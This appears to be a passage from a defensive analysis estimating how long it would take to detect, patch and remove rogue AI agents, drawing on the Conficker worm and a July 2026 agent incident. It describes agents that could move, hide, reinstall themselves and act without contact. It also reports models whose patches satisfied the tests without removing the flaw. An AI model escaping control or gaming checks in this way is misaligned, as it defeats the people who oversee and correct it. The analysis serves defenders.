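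AI could also write the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else about how the program worked. Few repairs passed. The models often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but left others open, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Simpler flaws are probably easier to repair, and both developers have released stronger models since. But people may stop working on a partly repaired flaw because they believe it is fixed.

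Defenders do not have to fix every security flaw. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had already passed 100,000, and that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. That is about 1,400 flaws, which is far more manageable if defenders can guess which ones attackers will exploit. But the percentage has stayed steady while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has presumably more than doubled too. Rogue agents could also try many flaws that human attackers never get round to.

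For some software, AI can now rule out whole classes of flaw before anyone attacks. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found along the way. Such proofs used to take experts years, and those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. For example, one of the new proofs rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs, for inputs up to a set size. Within those limits, defenders no longer have to find, report and fix flaws of that kind one at a time.

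### Installing the fix and removing what is running

The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, shows how long an outbreak can last after somebody has written the fix. It appeared in November 2008 and infected computers through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of all machines still did not have the patch.

Defenders disarmed the Conficker worm fairly quickly. Infected computers looked for instructions every day at a changing list of web addresses. A group of companies and researchers worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, which mostly cut the worm off from its authors within the first months of 2009. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

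Cleaning the infected computers took far longer. The computers kept contacting the addresses that the defenders now held, so researchers could count how many were still infected. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used these records to follow the worm in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted internet addresses per hour rather than per week because many providers give the same computer a new address every day.

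The number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. Asghari and colleagues think it stopped growing mainly because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. After the peak, the number fell by a roughly constant percentage:

infected machines after t weeks = number at the peak × e^(−γt)

In the median country γ was 0.009, a fall of 37 per cent a year. The fall was about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. If those rates continued, removal would take the following times.

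| Yearly fall | Half removed | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (slowest countries) | 2.7 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| 37% (median) | 1.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% (near the fastest) | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. The median fall works out at about 0.13 per cent a day, whereas defenders in the catch-up illustration started by removing 10 per cent a day.

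Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers, but Conficker infections did not fall noticeably faster there than elsewhere (P = 0.54). Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, which was a mistake because infected computers were also open to other attacks. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more harmful program, also appeared in the Conficker records.

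Rogue AI might be easier to remove than Conficker. The worm could go unnoticed on an old home computer, but a capable AI model needs expensive hardware, whose owner is likely to notice the missing capacity or the bill. Most such hardware also belongs to companies that employ people to look after it.

Cleaning up rogue AI might be harder in other ways. Conficker's creators had abandoned it, so nobody was working against the clean-up, whereas rogue agents could move, hide or reinstall themselves. They would also be harder to disarm, because an AI agent can carry on by itself when defenders cut its connections, while Conficker did little without instructions. Isolation would at least stop agents from helping one another, which could push a population below the size it needs to grow.

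Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, installing fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically takes three months. Most of these flaws are presumably among the most urgent, so three months is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate for patches in general.

### Buying time

Defenders who cannot work faster could still start earlier. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and widely available later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) calls the time between the two an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments and companies to use this time to strengthen their defences, because trying to stop the ability from spreading is unlikely to work for long.

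A buffer protects people only from those who don't yet have the ability. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the July agents ran on one of the most advanced models, inside the company that built it. The buffer may also be short. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be as capable as those that carried out the attack.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a buffer, this delay would apply at the most advanced companies, where the risk first appears.

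Ninety days is about long enough for some of the steps. OpenAI took 55 days to get from the first sighting to recognising the problem, and exploited flaws take about three months to patch. It is far too short for anything like the Conficker clean-up. The wait also helps only if people use it. OpenAI had several weeks of warning before July and resumed its tests the day after rebuilding the affected service.

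Even a modest head start for defenders could matter a great deal, however, because population growth compounds. In the slowest case of the catch-up illustration, 90 days of improvement before the outbreak would cut the agents' growth from about 485 million-fold to about 420-fold. This assumes that defenders improve as fast before an outbreak as during one, which is doubtful because people work with more urgency when they are under attack.

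### Estimates for each gap

Defenders can work on several steps at once, so the slowest step largely determines the total time. An outbreak that stays on the machines of a few well-run companies would probably end within weeks, or within a few months if the companies are slow to notice it. If agents spread to machines with many owners, defenders would probably need at least several months to stop the growth and possibly years to remove the last agents.

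| Gap | Estimated time | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing agents on one's own machines | Days to two months | Hugging Face responded within about two and a half days of entry, while OpenAI took 11 to 55 days, depending on the starting point | Moderate. It comes from one incident, and monitoring may be getting harder |
| Understanding the incident | Days to find the source, five weeks or more for a full account | OpenAI linked the two investigations a day after its alert, and the main reports followed on 26 August | Low to moderate. Both companies cooperated |
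| Writing a fix | Days at a well-staffed company, months or longer at many open-source projects | OpenAI's rebuild in July and the Glasswing ledger | Moderate for companies, low for open-source projects |
| Installing it widely | About three months for a typical urgent fix, years for the last machines | Moody's figure and Conficker | Moderate |
| Removing agents from one owner's machines | Hours to ten days | OpenAI began stopping tests within six hours of the alert and found the last model version after ten days | Low to moderate. OpenAI controlled the machines |
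| Removing agents from many owners' machines | Months to five years for the first 90% | Conficker's median decline gives the upper figure, and the lower one assumes that AI hardware is easier to find | Low. Nobody has tried it with AI |
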